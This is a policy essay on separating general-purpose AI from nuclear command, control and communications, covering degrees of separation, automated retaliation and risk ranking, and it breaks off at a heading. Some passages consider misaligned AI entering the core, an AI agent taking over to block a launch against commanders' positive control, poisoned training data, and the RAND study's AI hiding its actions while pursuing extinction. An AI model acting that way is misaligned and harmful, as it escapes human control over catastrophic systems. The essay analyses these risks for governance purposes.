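# Keeping the Strategic Core Separate from General-Purpose AI: What It Requires and Where It Could Fail

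## What the strategic core is and why some want general-purpose AI kept out

The strategic core of a state's defences is the set of functions whose failure or misuse could cause a catastrophe within hours. The main ones are warning of a nuclear attack, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, sending the resulting orders, and releasing the weapons. Some governments, officers and researchers want to keep general-purpose AI out of these functions. General-purpose AI means models trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude), and the agents that companies build on them. Proposals range from denying AI launch authority to excluding it almost entirely. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 officials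 and specialists, the organisers recommend keeping AI out of launch authority and the other most sensitive components.

Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, and much of it may not apply to Russia, China or the other nuclear-armed states. Even for the United States, the line between the strategic core and AI is hard to draw, because computers have been part of nuclear warning systems since the 1950s, and by some definitions a few of them already run AI.

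### How a nuclear order comes about

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the equipment, procedures and people through which a leader receives warning, decides and sends orders. In the United States it controls more than 3,700 weapons through more than 200 programmes. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists its five functions: detecting and assessing an attack, planning, convening leaders, sending and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces.

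*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) shows how these fit together by walking through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites and ground radars provide the first signs of an attack. Officers want both because sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. A series of conferences then begins over secure lines. The early ones are for assessing the warning data, and if the evidence of a launch strengthens, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details and discuss the response. The president chooses an existing plan or an option that planners at Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, have adapted to the crisis, then authenticates the choice with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including very low radio frequencies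 that reach submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and no one can complete the procedure alone. Managing the forces continues throughout, because bombers, submarines and missile silos run to different timetables and someone has to coordinate them.

Missiles fired between continents may leave 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and missiles from a submarine only a few. The lack of time matters most under launch on warning, which means launching after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A president willing to wait for the first detonations has more time to discover that the warning was false. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning or wait.

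The whole arrangement has to meet two demands. Positive control is assurance that weapons will work when properly ordered, and negative control is assurance against any other use. Specialists call the pair "always/never", and the two can conflict. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who lost the codes when the command post burned. A standing arrangement to retaliate even if the leaders are dead removes that worry but creates a way for weapons to be launched without a leader's order. Hays describes American planners struggling around 1960 to balance "fail-safe" against "fail-deadly" designs, and nobody has solved the problem since.

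An AI model would break negative control if it helped to launch a weapon nobody had ordered, and positive control if it blocked or garbled a valid order. A ban on AI would arguably also break positive control if it left warning officers slower or less informed than they needed to be.

### Why generality is the sticking point

The US air defence network of the early 1950s was called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current early-warning systems as also semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people working out what the tracks mean.

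The traditional software for such work follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, but it also fails. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, produced a false warning of a Soviet strike. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another. Both put nuclear forces on heightened alert, though in 1979 the officers who met to assess the threat did not go on to the missile attack conference. Investigators could trace each false alarm to a particular tape or chip, which is surely part of why people tolerate such machines. It also helped that parts of the core were already kept apart, with the organisation that sensed an attack separate from the one that would respond to it.

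Special-purpose AI is a model built and tested for one bounded task. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing an example for the US Space Force: software that takes an object's speed, shape and altitude and estimates whether the object is a missile, so that operators can throw out false tracks. Such a model learns from examples instead of following written rules, and its makers may not be able to say why it gave a particular answer. But the inputs are few, every object either is or isn't a missile, and engineers have records of past launches to test against. (They have no records of a mass nuclear attack, so even here the test leaves out the case that matters most.)

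A general-purpose model mostly lacks those assurances. If an officer asks one to summarise the intelligence on an adversary's submarine movements, nobody can list all the inputs it might meet, and there is no single correct summary to check its answer against. Any model that learns its behaviour from data can surprise its designers, including the missile filter, but a general-purpose model can do so in many more situations. Isabelle Williams goes further in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). Earlier safety reviews assumed that engineers could adequately test a technology and that it would behave largely as designed, and Williams thinks those assumptions may no longer hold.

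In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, judged language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, and brittleness is probably the weakest of the three complaints now. Opacity is still a problem, because a model that is right more often is no easier to check when it is wrong.

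A general-purpose model is also likely to be reused for several tasks. A defect in a missile-track filter damages one stream of data, but if the same language model summarises intelligence, drafts war plans and reviews software, one defect can affect all three. An officer who sees that the summary and the plan agree may then take the agreement for confirmation, which is the mistake that the rule about two kinds of sensor exists to prevent.

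AI could still be useful to the core. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, giving leaders more time to confer. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop saw the appeal, but some feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions. They also pointed out that governments can give leaders more time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine. The organisers knew of no agreed American method for comparing those alternatives with AI.

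### Four routes to harm

People who favour separation have several different dangers in mind, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

The most familiar danger is that a government lets an AI system launch a weapon, or take a step towards launching one, with no person in between. The usual remedy is a "human in the loop", a rule that a person must act before a system can take a given step. Four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements along these lines by early 2025, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments find it relatively easy to disavow launch by algorithm but have not yet formally renounced it. A few analysts have even argued for delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems.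 The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found no shared definition of "human in the loop" or "human control" among states (*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus*, 2025).

AI can also do harm when a person is firmly in charge, by distorting the information that person relies on. The error may begin in a feeder system, a system outside the core whose output reaches the core or the people who decide, such as a tool that picks out vehicles in satellite pictures. People then pass the error upwards because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which gets worse under the stress of a crisis. Shanahan worries especially that leaders will not know AI contributed to the information in front of them. For example, an analyst with no nuclear duties might use a language model to draft a paper, and a colleague might fold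 the paper into a broader assessment that reaches nuclear planners with nothing to show that AI was used. An adversary could also use AI to fake a video of a general or a head of state. Keeping a human in the loop offers little protection if that person has bad information, which is one reason the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle "necessary" but "woefully insufficient".

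AI can harm the core through flawed software even if no AI runs there. Programmers use models to write, translate and repair code, and a flaw that a model introduces stays in the program after they stop using the model. The flaw may be a mistake, or an attacker may have caused it by tampering with the model's training data. The United States is replacing analogue NC3 equipment with digital, so there will be a great deal of new code. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists expect that AI may blend into core systems "by default" as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. A speaker at the federation's workshop listed logistics and predictive maintenance among the low-risk uses. That seems right for a model that forecasts when a pump will fail, but a model that rewrites the pump's control software could introduce a lasting flaw.

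Finally, an AI may get into the core without authorization. It may be a hostile tool used by another state's hackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes a warning that AI in an adversary's hands could pose new threats to command and control. The AI may also be misaligned, pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. Shanahan expects it to be much harder to enforce limits on advanced agents than to direct them to a task. These risks explain the interest in physical barriers such as an air gap, the absence of any network connection between two systems. If the core needs outside data, engineers can fit a one-way link, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, though a false report can still travel in that direction. A workshop participant also suggested that an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch. A commander would then lose positive control,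 even if some people might welcome the outcome, and an adversary who learned of it might draw dangerous conclusions.

### How far integration has gone

Accounts of how much AI the core already contains seem to conflict, largely because they define AI differently. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that AI was already used in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing. The federation counts "classic" rule-based AI, such as the software that merges data from several command centres, and narrow tools that the US military has used for years. Shanahan seems to mean newer systems. The federation could not tell from public reporting whether NC3 used any generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

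In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Old equipment may partly explain the low priority, since workshop participants thought much of American NC3 was not modern enough to support AI in operations. If so, that obstacle will shrink as the equipment is modernised.

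Statements since June point towards more AI. In August Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, planning and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He was talking about military AI in general and also spoke of preserving human judgment, but a commander who believes this would be unlikely to limit AI to a minor role for long. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats, which is close to the warning function. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's strategy for joint command relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of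 its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. That would entangle nuclear with conventional systems.

These accounts suggest that the warning function uses older, narrower AI, while general-purpose AI is in use or on trial around the core. None of them shows a general-purpose model in the chain that carries a launch order. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, says militaries are integrating AI into all aspects of their operations, "potentially" including NC3. The public evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

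A lack of public evidence is a weaker sign here than elsewhere that something doesn't exist. The functions of American NC3, its main systems and its general procedures are public, but the Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 systems and official information about alert levels are classified. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to add AI, but they were speaking in an unclassified meeting, and secret guidance may exist. Outsiders know even less about other countries. The workshop's China specialists had little public information, and Shanahan thinks the boundary between nuclear and other systems is more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States.

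### What else might belong in the core

Some proponents would add strategic missile defence, offensive cyber operations and continuity of government to the core, and there is a case for each. Missile defence has to work within the same few minutes as nuclear warning, and the United States has said it will expand it greatly under the Golden Dome programme. A cyber operation that strayed into another state's NC3 could look like the start of a first strike; in Hays's scenario, the crisis builds through months of such intrusions. Continuity of government, the arrangements that preserve a legitimate leadership after an attack, affects who may order a launch if the president is dead, and American doctrine already groups it with NC3 in a single national leadership capability.

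There is no agreed list of what belongs to the strategic core. A long list would include much of the armed forces' everyday computing, where general-purpose AI is spreading fastest. A list containing only launch authority would be far easier to enforce, but it would leave the warnings that reach the president as exposed to general-purpose AI as before.

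## Choosing how far to separate

However a government defines its strategic core, it must still decide how much AI to allow in it. Proposals range from barring AI from a single decision to barring it from nearly everything, and they fall roughly into four degrees of separation.

The loosest rule is a launch ban, which lets AI do anything in the core except decide to use nuclear weapons. A stricter rule, supervised advice, lets general-purpose AI inform and support the people in the core, under safeguards such as testing and human review. A special-purpose rule admits only special-purpose models to the core, such as Northrop Grumman's missile filter. Full exclusion bars all machine learning (software that learns from examples) from the core and limits its use in feeder systems.

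| Degree | Launch without a person | Distorted information | Flawed software | Unauthorized AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ban | Closed on paper | Open | Open | Open | Almost none |
| Supervised advice | Closed on paper | Narrower, if people really check | Open, unless the safeguards cover programming | Open | Slow testing, skilled reviewers |
| Special-purpose only | Closed only with a separate ban on automated launch | Narrower in the core, open through feeder systems | Open, unless the rule covers programmers' tools | Slightly narrower | No help with summaries, plans or forecasts |
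| Full exclusion | Closed only with a separate ban on automated launch | Mostly closed, except for an enemy's fakes | Open, unless the rule covers programmers' tools | Narrower | Loss of tools already in use and of some outside intelligence |

The two strictest rules need a separate ban on automated launch because a machine can launch missiles without any machine learning. The Soviet Union built a system for automated retaliation in the 1980s. Rules on what a government may install also offer only a little protection against an intruder's AI. They leave fewer models and connections to subvert, but most of the protection has to come from physical barriers.

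### The case for letting AI advise

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on AI at the White House, argues for something close to a launch ban. In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. People sometimes shorten this to "no AI in NC3", which McGuire calls "profoundly wrong". McGuire expects AI to be hugely useful for detecting attacks and wants it throughout the system, with the decision to launch reserved for the president. McGuire sees few other clear lines to draw, though a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons might be one.

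In the same discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, describes what such AI might do. In a nuclear war, planners would soon lose track of which targets still stood, and a model could help them keep count. Better targeting might also let the United States assign fewer warheads to each mobile missile launcher, or assign conventional weapons instead, and eventually keep a smaller arsenal.

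US Strategic Command's position is closer to supervised advice. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, told senators that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-75, Part 7*, 2025). According to Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM commander says humans will control nuclear weapons*, which reports an earlier speech, the reasoning is that keeping the forces ready now involves an overwhelming amount of data. Refusing help with that data leaves a commander less informed without making the decision more human. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, lists AI among the things the Pentagon is adding while it rebuilds the whole nuclear force.

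Cotton's promise is about who has authority, but a subordinate without authority can still have a great deal of influence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University describes a hypothetical chain with no people in it, which starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. The president makes the decision, so there is a human in the loop, but the president knows only what the machine has supplied. A launch ban would permit this arrangement, and so would supervised advice, unless the safeguards required people to check the data along the way.

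Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, thinks critics should compare AI with what a president would actually have during an attack warning, which is a few minutes and a limited menu of plans that others wrote earlier (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026). A president who wanted to spare some of the targets in a plan and add others might not get a new plan in time. An AI tool could perhaps estimate the military effect and civilian deaths of a tailored option while there was still time to choose it. The result might be worse than what experienced advisers could produce in days, but the president would have only minutes. This seems to me the best argument for using AI near the decision, although it depends on the tool working the first time anyone uses it in a real crisis.

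In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, proposes using language models for a harder task, forecasting how an adversary would react. In one example, the United States is at war with China and considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model with profiles of Chinese leaders, their aims and their forces might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the Guam base and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. These figures are only illustrations. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several, and AI would have no authority to choose targets. Peters argues that nuclear strategy largely consists of predicting an opponent in unprecedented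 circumstances, so it would be irresponsible not to use models if they do this better than people.

But to learn whether that 10% should have been 2% or 30%, analysts would need a long run of similar crises, and there has never been one. They could test a model on past conventional crises, which would be better than nothing. Human experts have the same problem, though they seldom express their hunches as percentages that look like measurements. Peters also cites a King's College London study, in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts, as a reason not to hand them the decision. It is surely also a reason to be cautious about their advice. But Vaddi points out that designers sometimes build war games to guarantee nuclear use, so the 95% is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend it in a real crisis.

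Ford disagrees with Peters here, although both want AI to support decisions. Working out what a strike would destroy is close to a mechanical problem, but deterring a frightened leader involves psychology, politics and values, and Ford doubts that even very good AI could automate that. A government that chose supervised advice would have to decide which of these jobs the model could do.

It would also have to make the supervision real. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification programme, could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Ford does not claim to know whether the decisions get worse, but a reviewer cannot reconstruct much of the machine's reasoning in 45 seconds.

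According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the network and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab share the Arms Control Association's view that a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. The three organizations, partners in the Firebreaks project, consider earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They set out to write a menu of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises for the American case, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. The project does not depend on any one degree of separation. The partners argue that "human in the loop" describes a goal, and that someone still has to work out what an officer should do differently on a given day.

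### Judging each use separately

Lin declines to choose one rule for everything and offers five principles instead:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command, and governments should promise "meaningful" human control, because a vaguer promise would allow the automated chain described above.
2. The risk of using AI depends on a country's whole nuclear posture. A country without missiles in fixed silos, for example, would have less reason to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whether or not AI had caused it.
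3. International limits on AI are unlikely, because inspectors could not verify them.
4. Each country can still reduce the risk from its own use of AI through restraint.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for instance by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or by recognising authorized staff from the way they walk.

For the fourth principle, Lin gives six signs that a use is less risky. Mistakes would do little harm, companies already do something similar, and people have time to review the output. The output can also be checked against a clear truth, the rest of the system can carry on if the AI fails, and something independent of the AI can limit the worst outcome. Lin does not combine these signs into a score, since they measure different things, but the more of them a use has, the better the case for it.

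The test sorts some cases quickly. Predictive maintenance has most of the six properties. Peters's escalation forecasts have no clear right answer to check against, and the stakes are extremely high, though planners working in peacetime would have time to review them. The missile filter is harder to sort, because engineers can check it against real launches, but in an attack nobody would have long to question it.

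Lin's test applies to one use at a time, so it could miss the risk shared by several uses that each pass but rely on the same general-purpose model. A government that approved uses individually would also need someone to track which ones relied on the same model.

### The case for special-purpose tools, or for none

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, argues for special-purpose tools in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The former official would let general models organise a workflow but give the work to narrow tools that do only what a user asks. Testers would measure each tool's accuracy in its own mission and approve it only for that use, instead of declaring a model safe for government in general. On this view, safety and performance mostly go together, because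 an accurate, well-tested tool is also a safe one. This seems right for a filter that sorts missiles from false tracks, but less obviously right for a capable model with access to many systems, which may give an accurate answer and still be unsafe because it also did something nobody asked for.

Even in the special-purpose version, the general model that organises the work would have some influence, because it would choose which tool to call and what data to send it. A strict special-purpose rule would keep that model outside the core too.

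Few specialists seem to argue publicly for full exclusion, though the organisers of the Federation of American Scientists workshop come fairly close, as does Shanahan's objection to language models. Lin's account of the 1979 false alarm provides a good argument for it, even though Lin does not go that far. A realistic training tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, and Lin concludes that an AI merging all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. The AI could have been accurate, well tested and limited to one task, and still have been wrong, because someone had to look beyond the sensor data for evidence of the mistake.

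In principle, a general-purpose model could also look elsewhere and check whether anyone had scheduled an exercise. But it would need access to far more of the core, which advocates of separation are trying to prevent. A supporter of full exclusion would leave these checks to people and accept that they will be slower.

That would mean giving up more than a few experiments. The government would have to remove tools that early warning already relies on and do without the personnel checks that Lin favours. Limits on feeder systems would extend well into the intelligence agencies, where analysts use AI to search more images than they could look at themselves. Without the missile filter, officers might be more likely to raise a false alarm, which is the kind of failure the rule is supposed to prevent.

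A government can choose different degrees of separation for different parts of the core. Warning and sending orders take minutes, which leaves little time to catch an error, so a special-purpose rule fits them better than supervised advice. Peacetime planning takes months, so supervised advice is easier to defend there, provided reviewers actually use the time. No function needs AI that can order a launch, though some people disagree and their argument deserves consideration.

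### Automated retaliation

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (August 2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated system for nuclear retaliation. Their argument starts from what they call attack-time compression. Lowther and McGiffin warn that a hypersonic cruise missile might reach the United States six minutes after launch, whereas Soviet bombers would have taken hours. If the president cannot decide in time, an enemy may come to believe that a surprise attack could succeed, which would weaken deterrence.

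They considered three other remedies, each of which seemed to them to have serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, but it would have to accept that the strike would land. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or it could place fast missiles near its adversaries so that they had as much to fear as it did and would agree to negotiate. The fourth option they considered was a system that would detect an attack, select a response from options the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

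*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) details the design. Soon after an election, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data quickly and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis and announce to the enemy, the system would match the incoming strike to the nearest scenario and authorize the response by itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each task, and a person would step in if they did not. Lowther and McGiffin oppose the use of general AI, so their system could fully satisfy a special-purpose rule while firing nuclear weapons with no one present.

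There is a serious theory behind this. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, traces it to Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the study of deterrence. If retaliation is automatic and the enemy knows it, the enemy has less reason to gamble that a leader will hesitate. Lowther and McGiffin can also fairly say that the president would have decided in advance and in a calmer state of mind. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, and Lowther and McGiffin are right that learning the job during an attack is a bad idea. But a president could rehearse without any AI, and manual mode would provide nearly all of that benefit.

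Automatic mode is much harder to defend. Requiring several algorithms to agree protects against a flaw in one of them, but not if they all read the same false data, as they would have done from the 1979 tape. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent. The algorithms' agreement would also remove from the decision the person who might have noticed the error. A real attack might also fit none of the president's scenarios, and the system would still choose the closest one. Two months after the proposal, Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that its reception had been mostly hostile. One reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster".

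The name "Dead Hand" comes from the Soviet system, which Russians call Perimeter. Accounts differ on whether a machine or a person makes the final decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin describe a system that, once switched on, stays in contact with the leadership and, if contact fails, launches special missiles that transmit launch codes to the rest of the force. In Ford's description, sensors must also confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. But another article in War on the Rocks describes a system that passes authority to a junior official, who then decides. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls it "semiautomated". If there is such an official, the machine determines only when to hand over the decision, and the person who then makes it is not someone the leaders chose for the occasion.

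Perimeter still appears to be in use. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, and a former commander later described it as improved. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI. Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake, because leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths had less need to fire on an uncertain warning. That benefit depends on the system never mistaking an accident or a broken cable for a war.

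### Would any leader delegate a launch?

Many specialists think a ban on delegation solves the easy part of the problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the fullest version of this view. There is no training data from nuclear wars, and an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs. US law calls for a human in the loop. Above all, top politicians have great confidence in their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and dictators would be even less willing. In China, one man holds the authority to launch, and a study of more than 9,000 published requests for AI from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI for repeatedly finding and striking moving targets, while nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners chose long ago.

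I find this persuasive about the decision to start a nuclear war, though the Chinese figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a military might not advertise such a project. It is less persuasive about retaliation. Lin writes that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer make the decision to launch, but Lowther and McGiffin had already published one twice. They would reply that the president makes the decision beforehand. But in automatic mode, a machine would still decide whether an attack had happened and which response it called for.

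Dictators may also have reasons to automate launch. McGuire thinks Russia has a dead hand because its leaders do not trust their people to carry out an order, and because they worry about what would happen if a strike killed them. American leaders are confident that their crews would obey, so they would gain little from automation. A ruler unwilling to share power with a general might well prefer a machine, which has no ambitions and would not hesitate out of fear. Ford agrees that autonomous launch is unlikely in general but would not rule it out for North Korea.

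Delegation also looks more likely once a nuclear war has begun. Ford sees some logic in full autonomy for damage limitation, the effort to destroy an enemy's remaining nuclear weapons before they can be used, because speed would then matter more than almost anything else. Ford compares it with the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, which crews already allow to fire by themselves. McGuire would insist on a human for the first use of nuclear weapons but expects that, afterwards, "all bets are off". This would be a large exception, because ending a nuclear war early depends on somebody being able to stop, and a system that kept firing to limit damage could take that choice away from both sides.

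The ban is worth having because it would sacrifice almost nothing if the sceptics are right, and could matter enormously if they are wrong about even one frightened government. But it has to cover retaliation and later strikes as well as first use. Competitive pressure could also change what leaders are willing to accept.

### Dangers that bypass the core

Some of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war would remain even if a country kept all AI away from its strategic core, because the AI would be in someone else's weapons or in the country's own conventional forces.

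Submarines are the clearest case. They are hard to find, so a country that has them can expect to retaliate after any first strike and does not need to hurry. AI that picked out faint traces in data from satellites and undersea sensors could weaken that confidence. McGuire thinks that within five to ten years the United States will no longer be able to count on hiding something hundreds of feet long. Vaddi does not think the danger is close, but says that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines could change how the country deploys its nuclear forces. Ford adds that Russia and China also have much to lose. They keep their submarines in small protected areas near home, which an enemy could search more easily than the open ocean, and they rely heavily on mobile missiles on land. An enemy that found a submarine would still have to sink it. But a government that began to doubt its submarines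 could stay hidden would probably rely more on launching on warning, which would give the people in its core less time to think, even if it had carefully kept AI away from them.

Conventional warfare can reach the core from outside in a similar way. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites serve nuclear forces, the other side may conclude that a nuclear attack is beginning. Ford worries that an AI choosing targets for military efficiency could select a command post that controls both conventional and nuclear weapons. Ford considers this overlap between conventional war and nuclear deterrence potentially more dangerous than AI in nuclear command itself. The essay in AI Frontiers adds the threat of AI-guided glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, which steer around sensors and could leave a president less than ten minutes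 to respond.

Other catastrophes would not need nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, and summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and too little radiation to ruin all the farmland. The team found engineered diseases more plausible. A single disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team thought extinction might also be possible if an AI secretly made a few hundred megatons of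 very powerful greenhouse gases.

In each case the AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, win human help or hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Separation denies it control of nuclear launch systems, but that control matters least in this study, and separation does not protect the laboratories and chemical plants. Extinction is a very high bar, though, and Vermeer's team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. A nuclear war could start by accident and would be a catastrophe even if billions survived. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) also reports the study's warning that an AI with the wrong instructions and enough access and authority could cause considerable devastation short of extinction.

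Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, worry more about what AI will invent. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* points out that AI has made failed ideas cheap. A team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one long shot at breaking a code. AI agents can produce and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, and only one has to work. The same approach suits any problem whose answers are easy to check, and the paper's examples include finding undersea vehicles. Defences change far more slowly. Construction of the first of America's new missile submarines began in 2020 and is planned to finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late this century. An adversary could use AI to find a way to defeat these submarines long before then.

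As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, though they note that a country that made one would keep it secret. They also describe attacks that would defeat deterrence in other ways. A cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon might leave no evidence of who was responsible, and nobody can threaten to retaliate against an unknown attacker. A powerful AI outside human control might not respond to threats. To guard against a state finding a way to block American retaliation, they suggest a wider variety of weapons, so that no single discovery could disable them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race.

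They also want much more AI in the national laboratories, arguing that the United States cannot know what an adversary's AI might discover unless it runs the same searches. They propose a large computing centre for AI agents and expect nearly every part of the laboratories to use it. That would bring general-purpose AI into the places that design and maintain nuclear warheads, even if none of it ran in the command system.

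## Finding where the core begins

Whichever degree of separation a government chooses, someone has to turn it into a list of equipment. An officer with orders to keep general-purpose AI out of the core needs to know whether a particular radar, database or radio terminal belongs to it. The work can go in five steps:

1. List the functions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Rank each by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how long people would have to correct it.
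2. List the systems that perform those functions.
3. Trace everything that enters or leaves each system, including data, software updates, and the parts and services of suppliers that several systems share.
4. Mark where AI is present along those paths, and what kind it is.
5. Decide which systems to bring inside the boundary, which connections to cut and which risks to accept.

The United States has probably done some of this in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress has ordered an independent review of the safety and security of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, and it requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. Both would involve a good deal of tracing, though not necessarily with AI in mind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new round of reviews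 that takes account of AI.

### Ranking the functions

Shanahan separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of the president's authority, from NC3, the means of exercising it. An inventory that starts from the means will find the equipment already labeled nuclear, but one that starts from the functions can also find equipment without that label.

The trouble is that official functions are broad. In US doctrine, "force management" includes training and logistics, and "situation monitoring" includes information on "worldwide events of interest", which could describe a newspaper. The ranking has to narrow them down. A first attempt might look like this:

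| Function | Worst result of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a weapon | A nuclear explosion | Not once a missile is in flight | None |
| Sending an order | A false order, or a real one that never arrives | Sometimes, with a second message | Minutes |
| Assessing a warning | Leaders answer an attack that is not happening | Yes, until they act | Minutes |
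| Planning in peacetime | A flawed option on the president's menu | Yes | Months, or minutes if nobody finds it before a crisis |
| Scheduling maintenance | A part fails | Usually | Days or weeks |

The planning row is hard to rank. Planners have months to find a mistake in a strike option, but if they miss it, the next person with a chance to notice may be a president with a few minutes to decide. Ranking planning by the shorter time would be safer.

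Hays offers an illustrative ranking of AI uses by consequence alone. It lists as medium risk both software that sorts incoming information for a command centre and software that reroutes messages around damaged links and might accidentally leave out somebody who should be part of the decision. Taking time into account would arguably move both up, since during an attack nobody may notice the missing person until the conference is over.

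Some serious risks don't belong on the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* gives the example of a model that predicts how warheads age. Such a model poses little operational risk, but if poorly secured, it could leak technical data about the weapons. The leak would be grave, but it wouldn't cause a catastrophe within hours, so ordinary secrecy rules are a better way to handle it.

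### Counting the systems

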